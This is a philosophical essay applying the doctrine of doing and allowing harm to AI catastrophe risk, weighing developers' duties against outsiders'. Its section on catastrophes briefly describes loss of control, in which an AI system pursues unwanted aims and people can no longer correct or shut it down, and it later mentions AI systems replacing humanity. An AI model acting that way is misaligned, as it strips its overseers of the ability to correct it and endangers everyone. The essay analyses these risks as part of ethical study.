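# Doing and Allowing Harm in AI Risk: What Developers, Suppliers, Users and Outsiders Owe

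## The argument and the distinctions it relies on

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing the same harm, other things being equal. The modern debate goes back to the British philosopher Philippa Foot. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), she remarked that most people in rich countries allow others to starve abroad and that "there is surely something wrong with us that we do", but thought it nonsense to equate this with sending the hungry poisoned food. Philosophers have since argued over the doctrine in debates about euthanasia, the killing of civilians in war and aid to the poor. It also bears on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), since a few companies are building systems that might cause a disaster, while far more people could help to prevent one and do not.

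Suppose a company is training an AI model that its managers believe has perhaps a one in a hundred chance of causing a global catastrophe. A dentist in another country knows of a charity that works to prevent such catastrophes, but spends a spare $5,000 on a new kitchen instead. Either could have made a catastrophe a little less likely. Yet many people would say that the company must not continue as it is, but only that the dentist could have made a better choice. The reasoning behind this verdict has six steps, each of which raises its own question.

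1. Doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing the same harm. Not everyone agrees: James Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, maintained that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. Defenders of the doctrine therefore have to explain why the difference should matter.
2. The same holds for risks, so that exposing people to a chance of harm is harder to justify than failing to protect them from an equal chance. But nearly everything anyone does exposes somebody to some risk. Which risks fall under the stricter rule?
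3. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, do the harm that their systems cause. Between the company and the victims, however, there may stand a model acting on its own or a terrorist using it, and a rival might have built the same model anyway. Chip makers, cloud providers and paying customers have also played a part, and it is unclear on which side of the line they fall.
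4. Outsiders, who neither build frontier AI nor supply those who do, only allow the harm. That seems right for the dentist. It is less obvious that a government with the power to forbid the training run is in the same position.
5. Developers therefore have a strong duty to stop or to make their systems safe, and outsiders have at most a weak duty to help. Here one has to ask whether consent, compensation or very high stakes could lift the strong duty, and how much even a weak duty demands when the loss would be global.
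6. So developers should pay for AI safety. This is a claim about fair shares, and it competes with the view that those best able to pay should do so.

The first four steps are premises, and the fifth does not follow from them as directly as it seems to. The doctrine compares doing and allowing with everything else equal, but the company and the dentist also differ in wealth, in knowledge and in how much their choices affect the outcome. Not all of these differences favor the dentist's side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that avoiding a killing is usually, but not always, easier than preventing a death. Throwing a life preserver, for example, takes little effort. Similarly, giving up frontier models might ruin a company that sells nothing else, while a billionaire outsider could easily afford to fund a safety laboratory. The sixth step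 also has a gap, because a company that stopped training dangerous models would have met its duty not to harm and would need a further reason to pay for protection against other developers' models.

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the case against the companies with an analogy in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). A taxi driver proposes to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company deciding whether to release a powerful new model is in a similar position, with three differences: nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, the possible gains and losses are both vastly greater, and the company head, unlike the driver, has not asked the people at risk. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average.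 Häggström gives that figure serious weight but does not base a prohibition on it alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is a disputed way to make decisions.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

The argument covers two kinds of catastrophe. In loss of control, an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users do not want, and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. The result is mass death or the permanent loss of human control over the future. In mass-casualty misuse, people use AI to kill on a very large scale, for instance by designing a biological weapon. Developers use similar categories. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, includes a threat model for misalignment in high-stakes settings and a threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. A model is misaligned if it pursues an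 objective in ways its makers did not intend or had ruled out, whether or not it is conscious or malicious. The argument does not cover smaller-scale harms such as lost jobs and biased decisions. The distinction between the two catastrophes matters for step 3 because only misuse puts a human wrongdoer between the developer and the deaths.

Like the company in the example, some real AI developers believe that their own products might cause such an event. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI is so powerful that "these risks are serious", and the risks he listed included losing control of AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism (Amodei, 2026). That same month, OpenAI's head of global affairs repeated the call of the company's chief scientist for "extreme caution" in *The AI policy window is open. We need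 to act*, and promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard (Lehane, 2026).

Neither company claimed that its present models are likely to kill millions. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The argument is therefore strongest against the models developers are working towards. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei conceded that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but insisted that the right choices can make them very small.

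### Two kinds of duty and two measures of strength

A negative duty is a duty not to harm or interfere with others. A positive duty is a duty to help them or protect them from harm. Foot took both terms from a jurisprudence textbook and extended the second to cover acts of charity, which people owe "only in a rather loose sense". The dentist's duty to give to prevention, if there is one, may be owed only in this sense. In a later essay, *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot tied negative duties to rights to non-interference and positive duties to rights to goods or services, and held that it typically takes more to justify interfering than to justify withholding help.

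How much more depends on a duty's stringency, meaning how much it takes to override the duty. Stringency can be measured in two ways. The first is how much the person under the duty must give up to fulfil it. Suppose that a stranger will die unless someone pays for treatment, and that morality requires a person of ordinary means to pay up to $10,000 and no more. If the treatment costs $50,000, that person may decline. But nobody may kill a stranger to save $50,000, or even $5 million. The sums are invented, but most people's judgments follow this pattern. So does Foot's example, in which murdering someone for the price of a nice winter coat is far worse than buying the coat and sending nothing to Oxfam.

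The second measure is how much good other people must stand to gain before a duty gives way. In Foot's example, a driver is hurrying by jeep to save five people from the incoming tide. In one version, a lone man elsewhere also needs rescue, and the driver may leave him to die because the five would die if he stopped. In the other, the lone man is trapped on the only road, in no danger except from the jeep, and the driver may not run over him to reach the five. Five lives are at stake against one in both versions, but only the duty to rescue gives way. The duty not to kill might give way if five thousand or five million lives were at stake. Foot's 1967 article expressly left that open, and the doctrine does not settle the figure.

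A duty can demand a lot from the person who has it and still give way to other moral considerations. Parents must make very great sacrifices to feed their children, yet, as Foot noted, they may not commit murder to do it. An AI company could defend imposing a risk by appealing to its own losses or to benefits for others. Lost revenue will excuse very little if the company's negative duty is anything like as strict as the duty not to kill. Amodei raises the prospect that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which would benefit others. A developer has much more to gain from this second defense, and its critics have to say how large such a benefit would need to be to justify the risk.

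A duty's stringency is also different from the blame someone deserves for violating it. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that the philosopher Warren Quinn compared the right to keep the police out of one's home with the right to keep out ordinary citizens. The police can more easily have a good enough reason to enter, but their unjustified break-ins are, if anything, worse. Similarly, a rich outsider who could cheaply avert a catastrophe and doesn't bother may deserve as much blame as a reckless developer, even though a weaker reason would have been enough to override the outsider's duty.

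### Four ways of being connected with a harm

Which duty is at stake depends on whether a person does a harm or allows it. Foot looked at the person's relation to the harmful sequence, the chain of events that leads to the harm. Water running into a downstairs neighbor's apartment illustrates the four relations she distinguished. Someone who turns on the tap above a full bath initiates the sequence. Someone who keeps pressing a tap that would otherwise shut itself off sustains it. Someone who pulls out a plug that was holding the water back enables it. Someone who notices a leaking tap and could turn it off, but walks away, forbears to prevent it.

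For Foot, the first two people do harm and the last two merely allow it, even though pulling a plug is an action. She counted sustaining as doing because whoever keeps a sequence going "initiates a new stage of the sequence", according to a footnote quoted in Fiona Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. Philosophers still dispute where enabling belongs, and the question matters most for chip makers and for companies that publish their models for anyone to run. "Enabling" can also cover supplying a means, as well as removing an obstacle. One of Foot's examples is giving someone money and so allowing him to get back on his feet.

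A company that trains a model and then loses control of it looks like an initiator. If it keeps the model running after the first signs of trouble, it also sustains the sequence. The dentist who orders a kitchen forbears to prevent. But Foot described forbearing as failing to interrupt a sequence already under way, and no AI catastrophe is under way yet when the dentist places the order. Woollard has a good answer to this. If a rescue worker drives past a man whom a boulder is going to crush, the worker allows the man's death whether the boulder is already rolling or will start to roll several hours later, because the sequence is suitably independent of the worker's own behavior.

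Woollard admits that no account is complete until someone explains this independence. It cannot mean that the driver made no difference, since stopping would have saved the man. The gap matters little in the dentist's case, where the danger comes from other people's work however independence is defined. It matters more in the developer's case, because a model's later conduct results from the company's training but may still surprise everyone who took part.

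### Intention, omission and probability

Whether someone does or allows harm is a separate question from whether they intend it, so AI companies are not on the allowing side merely because none of them aims at a catastrophe. A driver who runs somebody over without noticing has killed that person, and a relative who watches a child drown in order to inherit has allowed a death while intending it. Foot's hospital case is the closest to the developers' situation. Doctors could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom they cannot move. They would not intend his death, which would be of no use to them, but Foot still thought that they may not make the gas, because they would be inflicting an injury in order to bring aid. She did give intention a smaller role, since letting a beggar starve in order to use his body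 for research seemed to her closer to a breach of negative duty than to a mere failure to help.

The distinction between acts and omissions also differs from the one between doing and allowing. On Foot's view, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than just allowing someone else to spoil it. An earlier paper by Woollard, *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008), treats the actor's absence as starting a very short sequence by omission. Conversely, a donor who telephones to cancel a standing payment to a starving child has acted, but has perhaps only let the child die. Philosophers disagree about both cases. But if Foot is right about the actor, a developer that skips a safety test before releasing a model cannot defend itself by saying that it merely failed to act, since the omission is part of how it released the model.

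Probability is the easiest of the three to confuse with the doctrine, because AI companies impose risks of harm rather than certain harm. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* observes that a poisoner who slips small doses into someone's meals may kill the victim even if there was a 20% chance of survival. The only person able to water a plant may guarantee its death by doing nothing, yet still only allow it to die. So a developer whose model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe does not become a bystander just because the catastrophe is unlikely. The definition of doing harm does not settle whether the poisoner's duty, at an 80% chance of death, would be just as strong at 1%.

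## Why doing harm might be harder to justify than allowing it

Arguments for the doctrine usually start from pairs of cases, like Foot's two versions of the jeep rescue. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard 2013) gives a pair in which the driver's own life is at stake. In the first version, Bob has been bitten by a poisonous snake and will die unless he drives to a hospital. On the way he sees a boulder rolling towards Victor, who cannot move. Bob could block the boulder with his car, but he would then die of the bite, and most people think he may drive on. In the second version, the boulder is lying across the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it downhill onto Victor. Most people think he may not push it, even though in both versions one of the two men will die whatever Bob does.

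Such pairs show that people treat the distinction as important, but not that they are right to. Woollard told Richard Marshall in an interview that the doctrine needs a deeper explanation, just as she would need one before accepting that harming people is worse on Thursdays than on Wednesdays. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, the second half of her survey, points out that abandoning the distinction would make morality either far more permissive, so that people may kill to protect their personal projects, or far more demanding, so that they must give up much more for strangers. The first change would help AI companies, and the second would require more of the dentist.

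### A say over one's own body

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) tried to explain why doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it by considering what it takes for a person's body to belong to them. He built on Foot's contrast between rights to non-interference (negative rights) and rights to help (positive rights), and asked what would follow if negative rights were not stronger.

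Suppose first that positive rights, such as the right to be saved, were stronger than negative rights, such as the right not to be killed, and that killing two people would save one. We would then be morally required to kill the two. But that would put them in mortal danger, and their own rights to be saved would together outweigh the one person's. Quinn concluded that ranking positive rights above negative rights is incoherent.

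If the two kinds of right were equally strong, Foot's man trapped on the road would be safe only if he stood to lose more than other people stood to gain by driving over him. Quinn argued that this comparison of losses and gains would then be all that protected him, and his own refusal would add nothing. His body "seems rather to belong to the human community", which may use it in whatever way does the most good. Something is a person's own only if their say over it can override the greater needs of others. That say includes agreeing to be harmed, so the right is not a flat ban.

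If rights to help and rights against interference were equally strong, an AI company could justify risking everyone's life, without asking anyone, simply by showing that the expected benefits, such as the cures Amodei hopes for, were greater than the expected losses. On Quinn's view, this would not be enough even if the calculation were correct, because the lives at stake do not belong to the company. Applying his view here assumes that the doctrine covers risks as well as certain deaths, which his argument does not show.

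In her 2002 version of *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder found a gap in the argument, noting that rights could be ranked in many other ways. Children's rights could take precedence over adults', or rights to the upper half of the body could take precedence over rights to the lower half. These rankings seem arbitrary, but each would give people some area in which their wishes came first, and she could not see why putting negative rights first was better.

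Woollard accepts this objection and tries to repair the argument with an idea from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A driver who hits a pedestrian imposes on him because the driver's behavior affects the pedestrian's body. Woollard calls this causal imposition. If morality required the driver to save the pedestrian by swerving into a tree, the pedestrian's needs would impose on the driver instead, because the driver would have to use body and car to meet them. This is normative imposition. Doing harm therefore imposes causally on the victim, while a duty to prevent harm imposes normatively on the person who must prevent it.

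Woollard then argues that nothing belongs to a person without some protection against both interference by other people and demands to use it for their good. A car is not really mine if other people may take it apart whenever they need to, or if I have to lend it out whenever that would make the world better. But ownership does not require other people to look after my things. If a passer-by with a spare umbrella lets me get soaked, I still have authority over my body. Nor could everyone have an equally strong right to be rescued, because each person would then have authority over everybody else's body, and nobody would be free to use their own. The doctrine provides the protection needed for ownership by combining a strong rule against doing harm with a broad permission to allow it. Ranking children's rights above adults' would not provide that protection, so Howard-Snyder's objection no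 longer applies.

The protection has limits. Woollard thinks that people must drive a heart-attack victim to the hospital even if it damages the car, and that they may speak even though this causes tiny vibrations in other people's eardrums. But she insists that the protection must still count for something in emergencies, or it would exist in name only. She concludes only that if anything belongs to us, some version of the doctrine is true, and she admits that a full theory would have to explain why our bodies do belong to us. An opponent can escape the argument by denying that they do, but that is hard to accept.

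A more serious worry, which Woollard discusses herself, is that the two kinds of imposition have little in common. Being hit by a car affects my body, while coming under a duty to help does not. She replies that both intrude on what is mine. Even if she is wrong, the case against AI companies still holds, because it depends only on the protection against being harmed and not on the permission to stand by, which the dentist relies on. Someone who thinks the dentist may be morally required to do a great deal can still hold developers to a strict duty not to harm.

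Woollard's account gives little help to a company that uses the same argument to complain that a duty to stop would take away its freedom to use its own chips and engineers. A duty not to train a dangerous model leaves the company free to do almost anything else with them. A duty to keep safeguards running on an existing model does require work, but Woollard's treatment of guns suggests an answer to the complaint. In most guns, pulling the trigger releases a catch that was holding back a spring, yet it would be absurd for a gunman to say that he had merely removed a barrier that belonged to him. Woollard therefore holds that people who have to protect others from a threat posed by their own property are not being made to serve them. The same reasoning applies to a company that has to guard a model it built.

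The dentist's freedom has limits. Woollard gives a person's body much stronger protection than their other property, so it is easier to justify demanding $5,000 from someone than a kidney. She also told Marshall that most people in rich countries should be giving far more to fight global poverty. It is even harder to see how a government could claim the freedom of a private owner.

### What the victim loses

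According to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kamm herself defends the distinction by comparing what victims lose. She argues that a person who is let die loses only life he would have had through the agent's help at that time, while a murder victim typically loses life he would have had without the killer's help. People have a stronger claim to what they have independently of someone than to what they would get through that person's help. Saving the dying person would also mean interfering with the agent. Kamm accepts that some killings share these features of letting die, and she thinks those killings are no worse.

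Hardly any of the eight billion people whom a catastrophe would threaten depend on an AI company to stay alive, so a catastrophe would take from them something the company never gave them. If the company stops work, a patient who will die in ten years unless AI finds a cure loses only what the company's help would have provided. On Kamm's account, deaths from delay are therefore not morally equal to the same number of deaths from a catastrophe. A developer who justifies the risk by pointing to future cures needs a strong argument to overcome this difference.

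Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, doubts that any defense of this kind can work. In his essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, Maria has to reach a hospital to survive. If Wilfred is lying hurt beside the road, perhaps she may drive past him, but if he is stuck on a narrow bridge, she must die rather than run him over. Yet Wilfred has no reason to care whether he is left to die or run over. He would not give up anything to ensure that a bystander had merely failed to stop the avalanche that crushed him, rather than started it. Carlsmith asks why Maria should have to give up her life for a difference that does not matter to the man she is protecting. It would be circular to answer that Wilfred cares about not being wronged, because the question is why killing him is the greater wrong.

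A follower of Quinn can reply that the doctrine protects Wilfred's authority over his body rather than his welfare. People often object to decisions others make for them, even when they would have chosen the same. This reply helps only partly, because that authority is of little use to Wilfred once he is dead. While alive, though, he had good reason to want a rule that kept other people from disposing of him. That reason is close to what Carlsmith calls a pragmatic justification, which rests on the benefits of having a rule, and his objection doesn't apply to such justifications. AI developers would still have strict duties under a pragmatic rule, since they know their models best and are well placed to stop them. But the rule's strength would depend on how well it worked, and it might be overridden more easily than a right.

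### Two drownings in a bathtub

The most famous attack on the doctrine is in Rachels (1975), *Active and Passive Euthanasia*. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the child's head back under if he has to, and watches him drown. Rachels thought that Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and that "I only let him die" was no defense. He inferred that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He thought it seems worse only because the killings people read about in newspapers usually have terrible motives, while the best-known cases of letting die involve humane doctors.

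Not everyone agrees that Smith, who drowned the boy, and Jones, who let him drown, are morally on a par. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a test by Kamm in which the boy could be brought back to life, but only by killing the man who was in the bathroom. Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

Even if the two men are equally bad, Rachels's conclusion does not follow, because he assumed that a factor that matters anywhere must make the same difference everywhere. Shelly Kagan, a critic of the doctrine, traced this to the "additive assumption" that the morality of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each of its features. The features might instead multiply or interact in some other way. Bob's choices about the boulder also differ mainly in that one does harm and the other allows it, yet they seem very different morally. If one pair of cases could settle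 the matter for all others, the two pairs would prove opposite conclusions. Richard Trammell argued that someone who cannot tell two wines apart when both are mixed with green persimmon juice has not shown that they are the same wine. Jones's greed and malice may similarly hide a difference from our intuitions.

Quinn replies that two unjustified acts can be equally blameworthy even if one kind of act is easier to justify, as in his example of police break-ins. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification. But if Jones would die rescuing the boy, he may stay out of the water, whereas Smith may not drown the boy even to save his own life. An investor who learned of a coming AI attack and kept quiet to profit from the crash would be like Jones in the original case. He could not appeal to the doctrine, which helps outsiders only when preventing harm would require them to sacrifice something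 that matters.

### Bennett's count of the alternatives

Jonathan Bennett attacked the distinction itself. In his view, people do harm if most of the ways they could have moved at the time would not have led to it, and allow harm if most would have. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because most other ways of moving would not have led to its death. But if a car is about to run over the slug, someone who leaves it there allows it to die, because only a few movements would have saved it. Bennett thought it obvious that the number of alternatives has no moral importance. He thought it seems to matter only because a harm that would follow from most of a person's options is usually harder to avoid. When avoiding a killing and preventing a death are equally difficult, he thought failing to do one was no worse than failing to do the other.

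If Bennett is right, we should judge an AI developer by how easily it could have avoided the harm. A company that could give up a dangerous model without losing much would have a poor excuse for keeping it, but a philanthropist who could easily pay for protection against the model would also have a poor excuse for not doing so.

Bennett's account has trouble with unusual cases. In one of Quinn's examples, dust is about to settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb that will kill Bill, and any movement by Henry would prevent this. Since nearly all of Henry's options would save Bill, Bennett has to count keeping still as doing harm, though most people would say that Henry merely let Bill die. Bennett answered that people can do harm by keeping still, as when a man who finds himself sitting on someone's chest stays there until she suffocates. He seems right about that example, but it does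 not make it any more convincing that Henry does harm by keeping still.

Woollard also disputes the claim that the number of options a duty leaves open cannot matter. A duty to take one narrow course of action restricts freedom more than a duty to avoid one. A company that is forbidden to train a certain model still has nearly all its options, while a dentist who had to do everything possible to prevent an AI catastrophe would have few left. The contrast is much weaker if the dentist only has to write a check.

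### How far to trust intuitions about cases

Many of these arguments appeal to people's reactions, so it matters whether those reactions are reliable. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first plan was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Other respondents chose between the same two plans, described by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved. When told that 400 people would die under the first plan, only 22% chose it.

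Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people mind a loss more than missing a gain of the same size. This is awkward for the doctrine, because killing looks like a loss to the victim and failing to rescue looks like a missed gain. Perhaps people's intuitions reflect the description of a case rather than a moral difference within it.

Kamm answered with an example in which everybody faces a loss. A plague of poisonous snakes will kill all unprotected people in a town within hours. A driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom, and can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person who is blocking the road. All six stand to lose lives they now have, yet it still seems wrong to kill the one, so aversion to losses cannot fully explain the judgement. Kamm added that the right baseline is normally what would happen if the agent did not intervene, however the choice is worded. Colombo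 (2024), in *Doing, Allowing, Framing*, takes a middle position, treating the distinction between doing and allowing harm as a useful rule of thumb for spotting when people are especially responsible for a harm. It is reliable in standard cases, but less so in strange or thinly described ones.

"AI will save a million patients" and "delaying AI will kill a million patients" may describe the same forecast, but people are likely to react to them differently. A gut feeling that AI companies are doing something terrible is therefore weaker evidence than a gut feeling about Bob and the boulder, and the case against the companies has to rely more on the reasons for thinking that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

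In experiments by Bartels (2008), participants judged policies that would knowingly harm a resource to prevent greater harm, or would let the greater harm happen. When they saw both options together, the total harm affected their approval, but the difference between doing and allowing did not. Woollard can accept this result, though it may seem to undermine the doctrine further. She thinks it permissible to destroy one rare tree to save several others, because a tree has no authority over itself that anyone could override. The result would be a bigger problem for her view if it held for people.

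### Judging everyone by what they could prevent

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject the distinction. They ask how much harm a company or an outsider could prevent, and how much each would have to give up to do so. An AI company should still act first if it could remove a large risk by changing its own plans and nobody else could do so with as little sacrifice. But if a foundation could reduce the danger more per dollar than the company could, the foundation's failure to act would be worse.

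The dentist would have much more to justify. Suppose that $1 billion spent on safety research would lower the chance of everyone's death by one in 10,000, and that smaller gifts help in proportion. With eight billion people alive, the $1 billion would save 800,000 lives on average, and the $5,000 spent on the kitchen would have saved four. These figures are invented, and real donations may achieve far less, but a consequentialist could not dismiss the deaths on the grounds that the dentist only allowed them.

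Consequentialism may not even support slowing AI down. Many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, favor a delay because extinction would destroy an enormous future, while waiting would postpone it only briefly. Critics object that, unlike an asteroid, AI systems that replaced humanity might go on to build a civilization of their own. A utilitarian who counts the welfare of all sentient beings equally would have to show that this civilization would be worth less than a human one. Without such an argument, the critics say, the case for delay depends on a special attachment to the human species, which is not a utilitarian value.

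They also point to people alive now. Suppose that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, and that AI medicine would otherwise save the 68 million people who would die in each of those years. The pause would result in 680 million deaths and prevent about 80 million in expectation.

Defenders of delay reply that nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious or care about anything valuable, so critics cannot assume that an AI civilization would be as good as ours. They also point out that the calculation leaves out future generations and assumes that AI would prevent every death from the first day of the decade. Even on its own terms, the calculation favors a pause if each year of waiting lowers the risk by about one percentage point, and some people expect a larger reduction. Other defenders say they value humanity's survival for its own sake, whatever a strict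 utilitarian would think.

The remaining reply is that no company has the right to gamble with eight billion lives just because its managers find the odds acceptable. This reply depends on whether people's lives belong to them in the sense that Quinn and Woollard describe, not on what an AI civilization would be worth or how many patients would die because of a delay. It is not a utilitarian objection, and it does not persuade critics who reject the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

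## From causing harm to imposing a risk of harm

Quinn and Woollard defend a rule against killing people, but a company that trains a risky AI model will most likely kill nobody. Anyone who applies the doctrine to the company therefore has to explain how a rule against doing harm works when the harm is only possible. The usual examples involving boulders and narrow roads don't help, because the victim in each is certain to die.

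In *Morality, Uncertainty*, the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach explains why the two simplest ways of applying a rule against killing to risky acts both fail. If the rule forbids any act that might kill someone, nobody may drive to work or light a gas stove. But if it forbids only acts that are certain to kill, people may play Russian roulette on a stranger and do almost anything else, since hardly anyone can be certain what an act will lead to.

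### Cut-offs and weights

One compromise is to set a limit, such as 1%, and say that an act breaks the rule only if its chance of killing someone is above that limit. But people can split a large risk into small ones. Lee-Stronach imagines a society that runs a small risk every week of causing a child to live in torture. The rule permits the risk taken each week because it is below the limit, even though it forbids the combined risk. A company could similarly divide a project with a 5% risk into ten stages of about half a percent each, all of which the rule would permit.

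A defender of cut-offs could judge the ten stages as one act, but it is unclear whether that act should also include the company's next model, all its later models, or even everything its rivals release. Lee-Stronach proves that the same difficulty faces any absolute rule that judges a risky act without considering the alternatives. Such a rule needs a cut-off, and unless its defenders can find a principled way to group acts, their verdict on the same conduct will depend on how they describe it. The rule also can't guide someone whose only two options are both above the cut-off, even if one is far more dangerous.

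Fixed cut-offs also ignore the number of people at risk. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine a button that brings a modest benefit but has a chance of killing one person that is just below the cut-off. You are about to press it when you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead. Clearly you should reconsider, even though the probability is still below the cut-off.

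The philosopher Charlotte Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, prefers a rule that applies at every probability of harm, including certainty. Under this rule, pushing a boulder that might crush someone is harder to justify than failing to stop a boulder that has the same chance of crushing them. Unruh does not commit to how quickly the reason against the act weakens as the chance falls, but the simplest option is to make the strength of that reason proportional to the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

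Suppose, for illustration, that killing one person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 others. A 1% risk of killing someone would then be acceptable only if it were certain to save at least ten lives. A one-in-a-million risk would need a benefit worth a thousandth of a life, which a quicker trip to the hospital might well provide. Splitting a risk into smaller ones makes it almost no easier to justify under this rule, because ten risks of 0.5% count as much as a single 5% risk.

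Weighting a wrong by its probability works less well for people who think that no number of lives could justify killing one. If a wrong has infinite weight, a 1% chance of it does too, so even small risks are banned again. Lee-Stronach suggests they could treat benefits obtained by wronging someone as counting for less and less as they add up. Such benefits would never outweigh a certain wrong, but they could outweigh a small chance of one. He then has to explain why helping a person should matter less because others benefit too. He answers that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it. This will appeal mainly to people who already accept constraints.

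### Risk as a wrong in itself

If someone plays Russian roulette with a sleeping man and the chamber is empty, the man may never find out. Kritika Maheshwari contrasts such cases of pure risking with those in which the harm occurs. On an account based on expected harm, the objection is that the man might have died. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk can wrong people in its own right, because it takes away options that would otherwise have been safe, and having safe options is part of a person's autonomy. For example, a trap on a footpath makes the path less safe even for a walker who happens to step around it.

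If Oberdiek is right, a company that recklessly released a dangerous model would have wronged billions of people even if nothing went wrong. But driving also makes streets less safe to cross, so Oberdiek needs another test to distinguish it from Russian roulette. He turns to contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. Whether they could reasonably reject a principle must depend partly on the size of the risk, since a one-in-a-million danger hardly narrows anyone's options. The strength of the survivors' complaint would therefore still depend partly on how likely the harm was.

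### The Paralysis Argument

Giving small risks a small weight seems to leave room for ordinary life if a trip to the supermarket is very unlikely to kill anyone. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that such a trip is very likely to kill someone in the long run. Their argument has five premises.

1. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm.
2. The reasons against harming one person are stronger than the reasons for giving someone else an equal benefit. Shelly Kagan pointed out that the doctrine needs this addition. Foot's driver would be actively saving five people by running over the man on the road, so it is not enough that killing is worse than letting die.
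3. Doing good has no similar advantage over allowing it. If you could use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or leave it for somebody else to save five, you should leave it.
4. Almost everything people do causes some deaths and prevents others. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, and so who the child is. That child and its descendants will do countless things that would not otherwise have happened, including causing fatal car accidents.
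5. Nobody can foresee these effects or has any reason to think that the good ones will outweigh the bad, and together they matter far more than anything the shopper can foresee.

It seems to follow that people should do as little as possible. Someone who sits still at home merely allows whatever happens. Someone who goes out for milk does a great deal of harm, and an equal amount of good cannot make up for it. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling a pair of enchanted dice that pay a dollar and are about as likely to kill a person as to save one. Believers in the doctrine would refuse to roll the dice, so it seems they should also refuse to go shopping.

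MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion that we should sit still as absurd, and think it counts against the doctrine unless its defenders accept a very demanding duty to improve the distant future. Accepting that duty would be unwelcome to anyone who wants to be strict with AI companies while asking little of the dentist, because the dentist would have to give up far more than a kitchen.

Unruh rejects two easier replies. The first is that the deaths are unforeseeable, but the shopper knows that some people will die, even if not which ones. Someone who knows only that a chemical will turn poisonous one day still has a reason not to tip it into a well. The second reply is that people may take small risks in everyday life. Unruh agrees that they may use ovens and cars, since a ban would leave them with little control over their own lives, but the deaths in the Paralysis Argument are close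 to certain.

Her own solution depends on ex ante risk, which is a person's chance of being harmed, as judged before the outcome is known. Suppose a rock is likely to fall from the rail of a bridge onto a motorway, and Ann swaps it for an identical one. The new rock will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different car. If it does, Ann will have done harm, but she has not put any driver in greater danger than before. If she had placed a rock on an empty rail, she would have endangered every driver below. Unruh thinks a shopping trip is like swapping the rocks. For any particular person living 200 years from now, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) builds on this idea and explores the principle that if an act raises nobody's ex ante risk, the reason against doing harm is no stronger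 than the reason against allowing it.

MacAskill and Mogensen had already objected to this kind of reply with an example from Kamm. A town considers buying a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in town would be more likely to survive, yet buying the ambulance seems wrong. Unruh answers that the rule applies to each harm separately, not to a person's overall prospects. The ambulance adds a danger of being run over, even though it reduces the danger of dying for lack of treatment. Similarly, a company whose product made one cancer more likely and another less likely would still be risking harm. This is plausible for the cancers, but the answer depends heavily on which harms count as the same, and a critic could say that both dangers in the ambulance case are dangers of death.

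### Why AI companies cannot use Unruh's reply

Managers who see a 1% chance of catastrophe differ from the shopper because they believe that the model adds to the danger facing each of the eight billion people alive, and they can describe how the deaths might come about. Their company is like someone who places a rock on an empty rail. It acts wrongly whoever is right about the ambulance, because if Unruh's principle is too lenient, the company would also violate a stricter one.

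The company might deny that it raises anyone's risk overall. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, but thought it at least as likely to be central to saving humanity. On Unruh's view, the possible rescue would not offset the added danger, just as preventing one cancer does not offset causing another. The company might also claim that it is only replacing a risk people would face anyway, because a rival would train the same model, but that depends on what rivals would do.

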